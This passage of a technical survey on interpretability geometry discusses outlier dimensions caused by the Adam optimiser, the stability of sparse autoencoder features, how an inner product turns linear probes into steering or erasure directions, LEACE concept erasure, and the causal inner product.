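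But other inner products pass the same test. Let Σ be the covariance matrix of the activations. If we rotate the stream by Q, the covariance becomes QΣQᵀ, and the inner product defined by the inverse covariance gives every pair of rotated vectors the same value as before. Whitening the activations therefore gives results that are as independent of the coordinates as plain cosines are.

RMSNorm also uses the inner product only to compute one number for each activation, which it then divides the activation by. It never compares the directions of two activations. Attention scores do, but they use the learned matrix W_QᵀW_K. Euclidean length therefore determines how strongly a displacement affects the normalisation, but a small Euclidean cosine between two concepts does not imply that they are unrelated in the model's computation.

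The answer also depends on where one reads the activation. Cosines taken just before the learned scales are applied differ from cosines taken just after. Moving the scales into the next matrix changes the cosines taken after, but not the model's outputs.

In a model that stores its unembedding vectors separately from its input embeddings, the scales of the final RMSNorm make every inner product reachable at the softmax, even though the residual stream just before it allows only rotations and a change of scale. We can rotate the stream, choose new positive scales, and adjust the unembedding matrix to compensate. Together, these changes can stretch the context embeddings along any set of perpendicular directions, and every inner product amounts to such a stretch.

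### Outlier dimensions and the Adam optimiser

Tim Dettmers found that a few coordinates in large transformers take values up to 20 times larger than any other. This is unexpected if the architecture treats all rotations of the residual stream alike, because a feature should then be no more likely to line up with a coordinate axis than with any other direction. In a model with 1,280 dimensions, a feature of size 1 in a random direction would contribute only about 0.03 to a typical coordinate.

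Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, looked for the cause of outlier dimensions in a model with 200 million parameters and 1,280 dimensions. They counted a dimension as an outlier if its value ever exceeded 6 in magnitude, and found 20 to 60 in a typical layer. They also measured kurtosis, a statistic that grows when a few values are far more extreme than the rest. The coordinates of a sum of randomly oriented features should follow a bell curve, which has a kurtosis of 3. The kurtosis of the model's activations was far higher, but it fell to almost exactly 3 after a random rotation.

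Elhage and colleagues then tested the possible causes:

- **Normalisation.** They replaced LayerNorm with a version that works identically in every rotated basis. The model trained equally well, and its extreme values were if anything more pronounced.
- **Rounding in the forward pass.** Computers store numbers with limited precision, which could favour keeping large and small features in separate coordinates. But when they rotated the finished model, its loss of about 3.02 barely changed.
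- **The basis used in training.** They trained one model with a fixed rotation between the residual stream and the layers. The extreme values disappeared from the stream but persisted in the layers' own coordinates. In another model, they used a different rotation at every read and write, and only small traces remained. Both models reached essentially the same loss as the original.

This left Adam, the standard optimiser, as the main suspected cause. Adam uses running averages of each weight's gradient and squared gradient to set a separate step size for every weight, so its behaviour depends on the coordinates in which the weights are stored. Plain gradient descent moves all weights along the gradient with one step size. *Adam Optimizer Causes Privileged Basis in Transformer* (Caples and Neuhaus, 2024) illustrates the difference with a thought experiment in which a network's parameters are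 rotated before training and rotated back afterwards. Stochastic gradient descent produces the same model as it would without the rotation, while Adam produces a different one.

Later experiments make a much stronger case that Adam is responsible, which Elhage and colleagues did not claim to have proved. *From Attention to Activation* (2024) introduces OrthoAdam, which computes Adam's running averages in a rotated basis. Models trained with it had much lower kurtosis and effectively no outliers. *S2D* (2026) cites evidence that excess kurtosis (the amount above 3) passes 100 under Adam and stays much lower under stochastic gradient descent.

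*BERT Busters* (2021) showed that disabling a few outlier dimensions, which alters less than 0.0001 per cent of the parameters, significantly disrupted six models of the BERT family. This is consistent with the rotation experiments, because a model trained with Adam comes to depend on its outliers even though a model trained differently can reach the same loss without them. Deleting an outlier coordinate removes something the trained weights depend on, whereas rotating the whole model, as QuaRot does to let it run on 4-bit numbers, spreads the outlier over many coordinates without losing anything.

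### How much the residual stream's axes reveal

Outliers involve only a few coordinates. De Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) tested whether the others are special too in *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*, which studied 12 language models from six families. They gave two models the same 627 sentences and matched each coordinate of one model to the most strongly correlated coordinate of the other. They measured the correlation on held-out sentences, then repeated the procedure after randomly rotating one model's activations. If the axes were arbitrary, the rotation would not change the correlations.

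Rotation lowered the average correlation slightly, from 0.27 with the original axes to 0.25, and the original axes did better in all 12 pairs of models. They also did better when de Varda and colleagues matched coordinates to brain scans of people reading the sentences, although those correlations were tiny (0.065 against 0.054 in one experiment and 0.071 against 0.052 in another). On average, the original axes also better matched linguistic features such as whether a sentence is grammatical or how pleasant a word's meaning is.

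De Varda and colleagues also searched for the rotation that gave the best match. This rotation matched better than the original axes for every model and target, usually by a wide margin, so they call the axes partially canonical. Most of the structure they measured lies along directions that mix many coordinates.

The preference for the original axes comes mostly from training. In untrained models of the Pythia family, the advantage over a random rotation averaged 0.003, statistically indistinguishable from zero. It rose to 0.014 by the end of training, with the largest increase after about 60 billion tokens. Adam may be the source of this preference as well. De Varda and colleagues suggest that if a few neurons supply most of the input to one residual coordinate, that coordinate could acquire their tuning, but they leave this for future work.

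These experiments test which axes are special under the ordinary dot product. Every rotated basis consists of perpendicular unit vectors under that dot product, so the experiments don't compare it with other inner products. Evidence for a privileged basis supports reading individual coordinates, but it supports the Euclidean cosine only if one also assumes that the privileged axes should count as perpendicular and equally long.

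### Why gradient descent favours near-orthogonal concepts

In *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models*, Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues (2024) give a more direct argument for Euclidean geometry. They ask why the ordinary dot product often reflects meaning in LLaMA-2 although the training objective doesn't determine it. They answer that gradient descent selects particular solutions from the many that fit the data.

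One model of language uses a set of yes-or-no concepts, such as royal or female. Each token corresponds to one full combination of values, and a context determines some of the values and leaves the rest open. For example, "The ruler of a kingdom is a" determines that the next word is royal but not whether it is "king" or "queen".

Let f₁ be the embedding of a context that determines only that the next token is female, and f₀ the embedding of one that determines only that it is male. Let Δ be the unembedding vector of a female token minus that of a token that differs only in being male. In the first context the male token should have probability zero, so training pushes Δ·f₁ towards infinity. In the second it pushes Δ·f₀ towards minus infinity. Each step of gradient descent adds a multiple of f₁ to Δ and subtracts a multiple of f₀. Over time these updates outweigh the random starting value,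 and Δ converges to a direction that depends only on f₁ and f₀. "Queen" minus "king" and "woman" minus "man" therefore converge to the same direction. Jiang and colleagues prove this for fixed context embeddings. If the context embeddings are trained too, and the vectors start perpendicular and equally long, f₁ − f₀ also converges to this direction.

The last result, that a token difference aligns with a context difference, depends on the metric, whereas parallelism among token differences does not. Gradient descent uses Euclidean length in the stored coordinates to measure a step, so the same algorithm run in stretched coordinates would align a different pair of directions.

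Their argument for orthogonality has the same structure. Suppose two concepts, such as female and French, are statistically independent. Telling the model that the next word is French should not change the odds of "female". The log odds are the dot product of Δ with the context embedding, so Δ must have a dot product of zero with the change in that embedding. Like the softmax, this step needs no inner product. If each concept's token direction also matches its context direction, the token direction for French can replace the change in the context embedding, so the two token directions are perpendicular under the ordinary dot product.

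In simulations with three to seven concepts, token and context directions for the same concept matched almost perfectly, as predicted, with cosines averaging 0.97 to 0.99. Adam and gradient descent gave similar patterns. However, with enough dimensions, the directions for different concepts were nearly orthogonal even when the concepts were statistically dependent. Jiang and colleagues suggest this happens because training makes concept vectors long while the dot products between different concepts stay small. If so, a Euclidean cosine near zero is poor evidence that two concepts are independent.

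The evidence from LLaMA-2 is weaker. Jiang and colleagues found that the difference between the model's representations of French and Spanish versions of the same sentences matched related token directions better than unrelated ones, but with lower cosines than in the simulations. They acknowledge that their conditions can fail in real models, where a token need not correspond to exactly one combination of concepts and the two kinds of direction match only partly. Lee and colleagues add that the proofs cover only the last layer and so cannot justify Euclidean cosines in the middle layers.

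### Sparse autoencoders choose a dictionary

Researchers who distrust the model's own axes often train a sparse autoencoder (SAE) to find better ones. An SAE turns an activation h into a long list of numbers z, most of them zero, and then reconstructs the activation as a weighted sum of learned directions:

ĥ = Wz + b.

The columns of W are the dictionary, and researchers interpret each one as a feature. A dictionary usually has many more directions than the space has dimensions, such as 16,384 directions for a GPT-2 model with 768 dimensions, so it is not a basis. Each activation therefore has infinitely many decompositions, and sparsity has to select among them.

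Training minimises ‖h − ĥ‖², often with a penalty on the sum of the entries of z, though TopK SAEs instead keep only the k largest entries. Yao and colleagues separate what the reconstruction error determines from what sparsity determines. If we multiply the activations by an invertible matrix A, we can adjust the SAE so that z is unchanged. But the error h − ĥ becomes A(h − ĥ), and A preserves the Euclidean length of every possible error only if it is a rotation or a reflection. The reconstruction loss therefore depends on the Euclidean inner product.

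Replacing W by WB and z by B⁻¹z leaves the reconstruction unchanged for any invertible B. The sparsity penalty restricts B to signed permutations, which reorder the features and flip their signs. For instance, the L1 penalty for the point (1, 1) is 2 if the dictionary contains the two axes, but only √2 if it contains a unit vector in the direction of the point. Most SAEs also forbid negative entries in z, so only the reordering remains.

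*Decoder-Preserving Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) constructs two reconstructions with equal squared error and equal sparsity, each more accurate than the other for some linear readout. An SAE can lose information along one axis or another with the same Euclidean error, and the loss function does not account for which of those axes later layers use.

### Changing the metric by whitening

If the Euclidean loss influences which features an SAE finds, a different metric should lead to different features. Sarawatula and Klindt (2025), in *Data Whitening Improves Sparse Autoencoder Learning*, tested one alternative on middle layers of Pythia-160M and Gemma-2-2B. They whitened the activations to give every direction the same variance and computed the sparsity penalty in the whitened space. They reversed the whitening before measuring reconstruction error.

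| Score (higher is better) | ReLU SAE | ReLU, whitened | TopK SAE | TopK, whitened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of variance explained | 0.813 | 0.772 | 0.837 | 0.794 |
| Probing accuracy from the single best feature | 0.757 | 0.812 | 0.754 | 0.809 |
| Removing a spurious correlation | 0.176 | 0.271 | 0.311 | 0.304 |
| Affecting one class without the others | 0.021 | 0.098 | 0.141 | 0.152 |

Whitening made single features more informative in both kinds of SAE but slightly worsened reconstruction. Its effect on the last two scores was large for ReLU SAEs and statistically insignificant for TopK SAEs. Sarawatula and Klindt report the bottom-left change as a gain of 372 per cent, but the starting score was near zero, and the whitened ReLU SAE still scores below the ordinary TopK SAE.

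Whitening improves probing with TopK SAEs even though they have no penalty for it to alter. The encoder and the dictionary are both linear maps that could absorb the whitening, and the reconstruction error is the same as before. Apart from the usual rule that dictionary vectors have length 1, a whitened TopK SAE can represent exactly the same functions as an ordinary one. Much of the improvement must therefore come from that rule or from the path training takes. As with Adam, the choice of coordinates can affect which solution training reaches without changing which solutions are available.

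### Changing only the random seed

SAEs can also find different features when the metric stays the same. Paulo and Belrose trained pairs of TopK SAEs on the same data in the same order, changing only the random initial weights. They counted a feature as shared if its encoder vector and its dictionary vector both matched it to the same feature in the other SAE, each with a cosine of at least 0.7. Two SAEs with about 32,000 features for a layer of Pythia-160M shared 42 per cent of them. SAEs with 131,000 features on Llama 3 8B shared 30 per cent. Many unshared features had clear interpretations, so a clear interpretation does not show that another run would find the same feature.

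*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) proves that such disagreement can occur even when the activations vary along only one direction, v. A TopK SAE could store v itself, or it could store two vectors that each lie 80 degrees from v, on opposite sides, and add them so that their sideways parts cancel. Another SAE could do the same with a different sideways direction. Both SAEs reconstruct every activation perfectly, yet the cosine between a vector from one dictionary and a vector from the other is about 0.03 in absolute value. A penalty on the sum of z would discourage this solution, because each of the two vectors needs a coefficient nearly three times as large as v would.

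This may partly explain why SAEs with such a penalty are more stable. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 TopK SAEs with different seeds on one layer of GPT-2. They called a feature stable if it reappeared in at least 95 per cent of the other runs, and unstable if it reappeared in at most 5 per cent. With 64 active features, 52 per cent of features were stable and 10 per cent unstable. For ReLU SAEs with a penalty and about as many active features, the figures were 81 per cent and 0.3 per cent, but reconstruction was worse, with the share of variance explained falling from 0.892 to 0.833.

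More training makes features more stable only up to a point, and about 8 per cent of features in the main TopK setting were still unstable after 10 billion tokens. In *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), stability rose with training for SAEs with 64 or 128 active features but stayed near zero for those with 256. Researchers can sometimes identify unstable features without training many SAEs. Six statistics from a single run ranked a random stable feature above a random unstable one about 87 per cent of the time.

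Stability also distinguishes trained models from untrained ones, which automatic feature descriptions do not reliably do. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, the stable features largely disappeared, but many features still received high-scoring descriptions.

Gerasimov and colleagues found that the unstable features from one run spanned nearly the same space as those from another, so these features are not simply noise. They reproduced the effect with artificial data in 32 dimensions, built from 80 features in general directions and 20 that all lay in one plane. SAEs recovered the 80 almost perfectly from every seed, but a feature in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time, because many sets of directions span the same plane and each run learned a different one. Where this happens in a real model, a claim about the plane would hold for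 a new seed, but a claim about a single direction in it probably would not.

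## How a metric turns a probe into a steering or erasure direction

Researchers often fit a probe to detect a concept and then reuse its coefficients to change what the model writes. They add the coefficients to an activation to strengthen the concept, or project them out of the activation to remove it. Both uses treat the probe as a displacement, which requires extra structure such as an inner product. Researchers who copy the coefficients unchanged are implicitly using the Euclidean inner product.

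### Probes and displacements change differently

Displacements belong to the same vector space as activations, called the primal space. Probes belong to its dual space, which consists of the linear functions that turn a vector into a number. A probe's coefficients shrink where activations stretch. In general, if every activation h becomes Ah, a displacement v becomes Av, but a probe w has to become A⁻ᵀw to keep its readings the same, since (A⁻ᵀw)·(Ah) = w·h.

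In the earlier example, stretching the second axis by two turned the probe (3, 1) into (3, 0.5). An analyst who uses the probe directly as a steering vector would add (3, 1) to an activation in the original model but (3, 0.5) in the stretched one. The second vector is (3, 0.25) in the original coordinates, so the same probe leads to two different interventions. In *The Information Geometry of Softmax*, Park and colleagues call adding a probe to an activation a "type mismatch".

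Yao and colleagues prove that in two or more dimensions, no rule that takes only a probe and returns a nonzero displacement respects every invertible change of coordinates. Suppose a rule turns the two-dimensional probe (1, 0), which reads off the first coordinate, into the displacement (p, q). Any change that affects only the second coordinate leaves the probe's coefficients unchanged, so the rule must return (p, q) again. But adding the first coordinate to the second turns (p, q) into (p, p + q), so p must be 0. Doubling the second coordinate turns (0, q) into (0, 2q), so q must also be 0.

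### The conversion an inner product supplies

An inner product with matrix M converts a displacement v into the probe Mv and a probe w into the displacement M⁻¹w. If M changes with the coordinates as described earlier, M⁻¹w becomes AM⁻¹w, which is how a displacement should change. When M is the identity, the conversion is easy to overlook because it leaves the d numbers unchanged.

The displacement M⁻¹w also solves a practical problem. Many displacements raise a probe's reading by a given amount ρ, and the shortest of them under M is

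v = ρ M⁻¹w / (wᵀM⁻¹w).

In *FishBack*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) build a steering method on this formula and treat the choice of M as the central question. Like Park and colleagues, they measure a step by how much it changes the model's output distribution.

Wang and colleagues blame the instability of several popular steering methods on the assumption that activation space is Euclidean. This criticism applies most directly to methods that add a probe's coefficients to the activations. Some of the methods they name instead add a difference between activations, which is already a displacement and needs no conversion. For these methods, a metric is needed only to determine whether a shorter displacement, as measured by that metric, would have the same effect on the concept.

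Copying a probe's coefficients to get a steering or erasure direction is consistent under some changes of basis. Yao and colleagues show that a fixed inner product gives a conversion that respects rotations and reflections, and that the resulting direction, though not its length, also survives uniform scaling. RMSNorm allows only these changes in the residual stream, so a copied probe has a well-defined direction there. Li and colleagues' Inference-Time Intervention, a method for making models more truthful, handles the length by scaling the step to the standard deviation of the activations along the chosen direction. The inverse covariance of the activations also gives a consistent conversion, so consistency alone is not a reason to prefer the Euclidean one. Inside an attention head, the allowed changes can stretch axes unequally, so copying the coefficients is not consistent there.

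### Why the best probe can point away from the mean difference

Suppose activations have two coordinates, and half of the texts express a concept. The mean activation for texts with the concept minus the mean for texts without it is δ = (1, 0). Within each group, both coordinates have variance 1 and their correlation is 0.8, so the covariance matrix is

Σ = [[1, 0.8], [0.8, 1]].

Linear discriminant analysis (LDA), a classical method for separating two groups, uses the probe w = Σ⁻¹δ. If both groups are Gaussian with the same covariance, no other classifier does better. Here w is a multiple of (1, −0.8), which is about 39 degrees from the mean difference δ under the Euclidean inner product.

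The second coordinate has the same average in both groups, so by itself it gives no information about the concept. But it shares much of the first coordinate's random variation, and subtracting 0.8 times its value from the first coordinate cancels the shared part. The variance of the reading falls from 1 to 0.36, while the gap between the group averages stays at 1. With Gaussian groups, accuracy rises from 69 per cent using the first coordinate alone to 80 per cent using both.

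Under the inverse-covariance metric, M = Σ⁻¹, the probe and the mean difference correspond exactly. Mδ is the LDA probe by definition, and the reverse conversion multiplies the probe by Σ, which turns (1, −0.8) into (0.36, 0), a multiple of δ. The copied probe and the mean difference are each the shortest way to raise the reading of (1, −0.8) by 1, but under different metrics:

| Displacement that raises the reading by 1 | Euclidean length | Length under Σ⁻¹ |
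|---|---|---|
| Copied probe, (0.61, −0.49) | 0.78 | 1.74 |
| Mean difference, (1, 0) | 1.00 | 1.67 |

Steering with the copied probe also lowers the second coordinate by 0.49, although the two groups have the same average there. If a later layer uses that coordinate for something else, the change will interfere with that use.

A small Euclidean cosine between a probe and a steering direction may therefore result only from correlated activations. The cosine is 0.78 in the example, but for other mean differences it could be as low as 2√κ/(1 + κ), where κ is the ratio of the largest to the smallest variance along any direction. This limit is 0.6 in the example, where κ is 9, and 0.02 when κ is 10,000. If the variances are unequal enough, cosines as low as those in *Spillover-Aware Multi-Value Steering for Pluralistic LLM Alignment* could occur even if every steering direction matched its probe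 exactly under the inverse-covariance metric. Converting the probes with this metric before comparing them with the steering directions would be a better test.

### Weights and activation patterns in brain recordings

Neuroscientists ran into this problem when they trained linear classifiers on brain recordings and read the weights as a map of where a mental process takes place. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, explain why such maps can mislead. In their simplest example, one sensor picks up a brain signal plus the heartbeat, and another picks up only the heartbeat. The best classifier subtracts the second from the first, so it gives both sensors equally large weights even though the second picks up no brain signal. Haufe and colleagues warn that a surgeon who relied on such weights might cut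 in the wrong place.

Haufe and colleagues call the weights an extraction filter. The corresponding activation pattern records how strongly the extracted signal appears in each sensor. They prove that a filter w has exactly one such pattern if the remaining noise is uncorrelated with the filter's output:

a = Σw / Var(w·x),

where Σ is the covariance of the recordings x. Apart from its length, this is the conversion M⁻¹w with M = Σ⁻¹. Here Σ covers all the data rather than the variation within each group, but for an LDA probe both versions give the direction of the mean difference.

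They tested the formula on 100 simulated datasets with 64 sensors each, where they knew the true pattern. The patterns they recovered from classifiers had correlations of 0.96 to 0.99 with the true one. The raw weights had a correlation of only 0.44 without regularisation, and 0.65 and 0.76 with two common penalties. The weights also varied much more than the patterns from one dataset to the next. The method is still in use. *Spatiotemporal Decoding of Explore-Exploit Decisions in the Human Brain* applies it to magnetic recordings of brain activity, but keeps only the size of each entry because correlated sources and regularisation can affect the sign.

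For a probe fitted by ordinary least squares, the pattern is the covariance between each coordinate and the label. With two groups, this is proportional to the difference between their means. A researcher with labelled examples can therefore get the same direction by subtracting one group's mean from the other's, without fitting a probe and converting it.

Multiplying the probe by Σ no longer recovers the mean difference if the probe was fitted with a penalty on its coefficients. Ridge regression, which penalises their squared Euclidean length, gives the probe (Σ + λI)⁻¹δ, where λ sets the strength of the penalty. With λ = 1, the example's probe points along (1, −0.4), about 22 degrees from the mean difference. Multiplying it by Σ overshoots to (1, 0.59), about 30 degrees off on the other side, whereas multiplying by Σ + λI would recover the mean difference exactly. Researchers commonly fit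 probes with such a penalty, so converting them with the plain covariance can give a direction further from the mean difference than the raw coefficients.

Even the correct pattern describes what varies together in the data, which may not be what the model uses. Haufe and colleagues acknowledge that a pattern also includes other processes that correlate with the one being studied. If the French texts in a sample are mostly about men, converting a probe with the covariance won't separate language from gender.

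### Removing a direction under a metric

Under the metric M, the matrix that projects out a displacement v is

P = I − vvᵀM / (vᵀMv).

Erasure applies the probe Mv to an activation h and subtracts the multiple of v that makes the probe's reading zero. It therefore needs both a displacement to subtract and a probe to determine how much to subtract. If the analyst has only one of these vectors, the metric M gives the other.

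If the analyst starts with a displacement, every metric removes the same direction, but what remains depends on the metric. In the example, with v = (1, 0) and activations measured from the overall mean, the Euclidean projection turns (h₁, h₂) into (0, h₂). The inverse-covariance projection turns it into (0.8h₂, h₂), replacing the first coordinate with the value predicted from the second.

Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters (2025), in *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal*, prove that if two projections delete the same directions, an unregularised linear model refitted afterwards makes the same predictions with either one, provided its loss has a unique minimum. The metric matters when the classifier has a penalty on its coefficients or when the later layers stay fixed, as they usually do in interpretability research. For example, a fixed readout that adds the two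 coordinates of its input would return 1 for the point (3, 1) after the Euclidean projection and 1.8 after the other.

Starting with a probe is riskier, because the metric then determines which direction is erased. Suppose the best probe is w = (1, −0.8). Under the inverse-covariance metric, w converts to a multiple of (1, 0), and removing that direction makes the two group means equal. Under the identity metric, w stays (1, −0.8), and removing it leaves the means different. The original probe then outputs zero for every input, but a new probe can still identify the concept with 59 per cent accuracy, where chance is 50.

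Iterative nullspace projection (INLP), an earlier erasure method, deals with this by training a classifier, projecting out its coefficients and repeating. In the two-dimensional example, the second round would delete everything that was left. Larger spaces take longer to exhaust, but INLP can still remove many dimensions. *LEACE* (Belrose et al., 2023) used it to remove information about parts of speech from BERT, an early language model from Google. After 20 rounds, INLP had removed 360 dimensions, compared with 17 for the paper's own method, and a classifier could still do better than always guessing the most common category.

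### LEACE and the exact scope of its theorem

LEACE, short for least-squares concept erasure, aims to make a concept undetectable to linear classifiers while changing the activations as little as possible. Belrose and colleagues first prove that three conditions are equivalent:

- no linear predictor can achieve a lower expected loss than a constant guess, for any convex loss function;
- every class has the same mean activation;
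- the activations have zero covariance with the class labels.

A linear eraser P succeeds exactly when it sends every covariance between the activations and the labels to zero. For a concept with two values, this means sending the mean difference δ to zero. The condition doesn't constrain what P does to other directions, so many erasers satisfy it.

LEACE picks one of them. Let μ be the mean activation, Σ the covariance of all activations, and W = Σ^(−1/2) the matrix that whitens them. Let Π be the ordinary orthogonal projection onto the whitened covariances between activations and labels. Then

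r(x) = x − W⁻¹ΠW(x − μ).

The formula centres and whitens the activation, finds the part that correlates with the concept, reverses the whitening and subtracts the result from the original activation. If Σ has no inverse, the formula uses a pseudoinverse instead. With two classes, the formula reduces to the general projection with v = δ and M = Σ⁻¹. In the example, this is the eraser that turns (h₁, h₂) into (0.8h₂, h₂).

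Belrose and colleagues measure the size of an edit by the average of (r(x) − x)ᵀM(r(x) − x), where the matrix M defines the inner product. They prove that LEACE minimises this average for every M, among all affine erasers (a matrix plus a constant shift) that satisfy the condition. So the same eraser makes the smallest edit whether M is the identity, which gives Euclidean length, or the inverse covariance.

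The example shows how M drops out. Any matrix that sends (1, 0) to zero turns (h₁, h₂) into (ah₂, bh₂) for some numbers a and b. Across all texts, the first coordinate has variance 1.25, because the gap between the groups adds 0.25. The average size of the edit then works out as

0.61 m₁₁ + dᵀMd, with d = (a − 0.8, b − 1),

where m₁₁ is the top-left entry of M. The first term doesn't depend on a or b, and the second is positive unless d is zero. The best choice is therefore a = 0.8 and b = 1 for every positive definite M. The Euclidean projection has a = 0, so its average squared edit is 1.25 even by Euclidean length, about twice the LEACE value of 0.61. An orthogonal projection finds the nearest point on a given line, but erasure doesn't require the results to lie on that particular line.

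In higher dimensions, we can choose coordinates in which M is diagonal, so the total error is a weighted sum of the errors in each coordinate. The best replacement for each coordinate is the closest linear function of the activation that is uncorrelated with the concept. The coordinate's weight scales its error but doesn't change which replacement is best.

The abstract's phrase "a broad class of norms" therefore means all norms that come from a single inner product. This excludes, for example, the sum of absolute changes and metrics that vary from point to point. Belrose and colleagues suggest thinking of M as a local approximation to a measure such as the Kullback–Leibler divergence, but the matrix in that approximation generally changes with the activation, while the theorem assumes a fixed M. The solution is unique if M is positive definite and the activations vary in every direction.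 If M gives some direction zero length, LEACE is still optimal, but other erasers can be optimal too.

The theorem makes the choice of M irrelevant, but LEACE still uses an inner product, the inverse covariance, which comes from averaging over the data and requiring zero covariance. LEACE therefore gives equivalent results after any invertible change of coordinates, unlike the Euclidean projection. Its results can differ between samples of text, so the analyst still has to decide which texts to average over.

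### What remains after erasure

LEACE's guarantee covers only linear predictors with convex losses, so some information about the concept can survive erasure. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) points out that groups with equal means can still differ in how their members rank on a linear score. For example, if three quarters of one group score −1 and the rest score 3, while everyone in the other group scores 0, both means are 0. But a random member of the second group outscores a random member of the first 75 per cent of the time, and if the groups are equally large, a threshold between −1 and 0 classifies seven eighths of all members correctly. Later layers of a neural network are also nonlinear, so they could recover the concept even where no linear predictor can.

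Belrose and colleagues tested LEACE by removing gender from BERT's embeddings of short biographies and then predicting each person's profession. The typical gap between men and women in how often their profession was predicted correctly fell from 0.198 to 0.084, while accuracy fell only from 79.3 to 77.3 per cent. When they refitted the profession classifier to the erased embeddings, the gap rose to 0.158, even though gender was no longer linearly detectable.

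They also compared LEACE with spectral attribute removal (SAL) by using each to remove part-of-speech information from the input to every layer of several language models. SAL deletes the corresponding directions with a Euclidean projection. The table gives the resulting loss for four of the models in bits per byte of text (lower is better).

| Model | No erasure | Random directions | LEACE | SAL |
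|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 0.69 | 0.69 | 1.73 | 3.24 |
| LLaMA 30B | 0.62 | 0.62 | 1.96 | 3.16 |
| Pythia 160M | 0.90 | 0.99 | 2.79 | 3.53 |
| Pythia 12B | 0.62 | 0.63 | 3.20 | 4.69 |

With SAL, all four models did worse than a baseline that uses only token frequencies, which scores 2.90 on the LLaMA data and 2.66 on the Pythia data. With LEACE, the LLaMA models still did much better than that baseline, but the two Pythia models did not. Belrose and colleagues conclude that using SAL alone would have led them to overestimate how much the models depend on parts of speech. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the metric, because their version of SAL also lacked LEACE's adjustment for the mean.

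At some layers, repeated erasure with LEACE made the activations grow until the computation failed, because a projection that isn't orthogonal in the Euclidean sense can lengthen vectors. Belrose and colleagues fixed this by mixing LEACE with the Euclidean projection whenever LEACE would increase the total variance. The mixture still erases the concept, since both components do, but it is no longer the smallest possible edit.

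An analyst who wants to protect a particular variable may have good reason to reject LEACE. It makes the smallest edit under every inner product, but that edit can change the activations' covariance with the protected variable. Holstege and colleagues consider a program that screens job applications, where gender correlates with profession. Their method, SPLICE, makes the smallest edit that erases a concept, such as gender, while keeping the activations' covariance with a second variable, such as profession, exactly as it was. If that covariance pointed along (0, 1) in the two-dimensional example, LEACE would change it to (0.8, 1), while SPLICE would leave it unchanged. The Euclidean projection is the only eraser that preserves it here.

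## The causal inner product

LEACE takes its metric from the covariance of a sample of activations and does not specify which concepts should count as unrelated. Park and colleagues start from that question and argue that two concepts should be orthogonal whenever each can vary freely without the other. For example, a word's language can change without changing whether the word refers to a man or a woman. A causal inner product is an inner product that makes all such pairs orthogonal. The theory covers only the softmax, the last step of a language model.

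### Concepts as word pairs

For Park and colleagues, a concept is any factor of variation that people can change in isolation. Formally, it is a hidden variable W that depends on the context and influences the next word. They consider only concepts with two values and order the values, so male⇒female is 0 for male and 1 for female. Reversing the order reverses the sign of the concept's direction. They also assume that the next word reveals the concept's value, as "king" reveals male.

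A set of counterfactual pairs then specifies the concept. These are pairs of words that differ only in W, such as "king" and "queen" or "actor" and "actress". People only need to be able to say what the concept is, and the model need not contain a variable for sex or language. The speaker in *What (and Why) is a Linear Representation?* remarks that concepts need no "ontological status for the model".

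Two concepts are causally separable if every combination of their values is possible. Male⇒female and English⇒French are separable because "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" cover all four combinations. English⇒French and English⇒Russian are not, because no word can be both French and Russian.

Separability depends on which combinations are possible, not on how often they occur. Sex and language would be correlated if most French texts were about men, but they would still be separable. However, the argument about gradient descent by Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues relies on statistical independence, which such a correlation would rule out.

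### From word pairs to steering directions

A concept has an unembedding direction γ̄_W if, for every counterfactual pair, the second word's vector minus the first's is a positive multiple of γ̄_W. As the "king" and "queen" example showed, this direction then works as a probe on contexts, a result Park and colleagues call the measurement theorem. The multiple can differ between pairs, so a given context may affect the odds of "queen" over "king" more strongly than those of "reine" over "roi", but the same direction predicts both.

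Contexts also have concept directions. Changing "He is the monarch of England," to "She is the monarch of England," makes female words more probable and should not change the relative probability of English and French words. The embedding direction λ̄_W is the direction shared by all context differences that raise the probability of W = 1 without affecting any concept separable from W.

These requirements become simple equations at the softmax. Let Δ be the second context embedding minus the first. The log odds of "queen" against "king" change by Δ·(γ(queen) − γ(king)), and they must rise. The log odds of "roi" against "king" change by Δ·(γ(roi) − γ(king)), and they must stay the same. Therefore

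λ̄_W·γ̄_W > 0, and λ̄_W·γ̄_Z = 0 for every Z separable from W.

The intervention theorem follows directly. If we add cλ̄_W to any context embedding, the log odds of female against male rise in proportion to c for words of a given language, while the log odds of French against English don't change for words of a given sex. λ̄_W is therefore a steering direction that doesn't affect separable concepts.

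In the earlier two-dimensional example, the difference for male⇒female was (1, 1) and the difference for English⇒French was (1, −1). A steering direction for sex must have a zero dot product with (1, −1), so it is also (1, 1). After stretching, the two differences become (1, 2) and (1, −2), and the steering direction becomes (1, 0.5). Steering with (1, 2) in the stretched model would also change the language, because the dot product of (1, 2) and (1, −2) is −3.

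No inner product has been needed so far, because every dot product pairs a context with a word. Suppose d − 1 concepts are separable from W, and their directions, together with γ̄_W, form a basis. The d − 1 equations then restrict the steering direction to a single line, and the inequality determines which way it points along that line, so the steering direction is already fixed. In practice, though, solving the equations for the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA-2, where d = 4,096, would require 4,095 other concepts. The alternative is to find pairs of prompts that differ in exactly one concept, which Park and colleagues consider difficult.

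### The definition and the unification theorem

A matrix M defines a causal inner product on differences between unembedding vectors if

γ̄_WᵀMγ̄_Z = 0

for every pair of causally separable concepts W and Z. Park and colleagues don't derive this property from the model. In the talk, the speaker calls it something "we're going to input" and notes that the Euclidean inner product generally lacks it.

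Under the unification theorem, Mγ̄_W is the steering direction λ̄_W, up to a positive factor, for any concept W with enough separable companions to complete a basis. The proof is that Mγ̄_W meets the two conditions above. Its dot product with γ̄_W is γ̄_WᵀMγ̄_W, which is positive because M is positive definite. Its dot product with γ̄_Z is γ̄_WᵀMγ̄_Z, which is zero by definition. Only one direction meets both conditions, so Mγ̄_W must be that direction.

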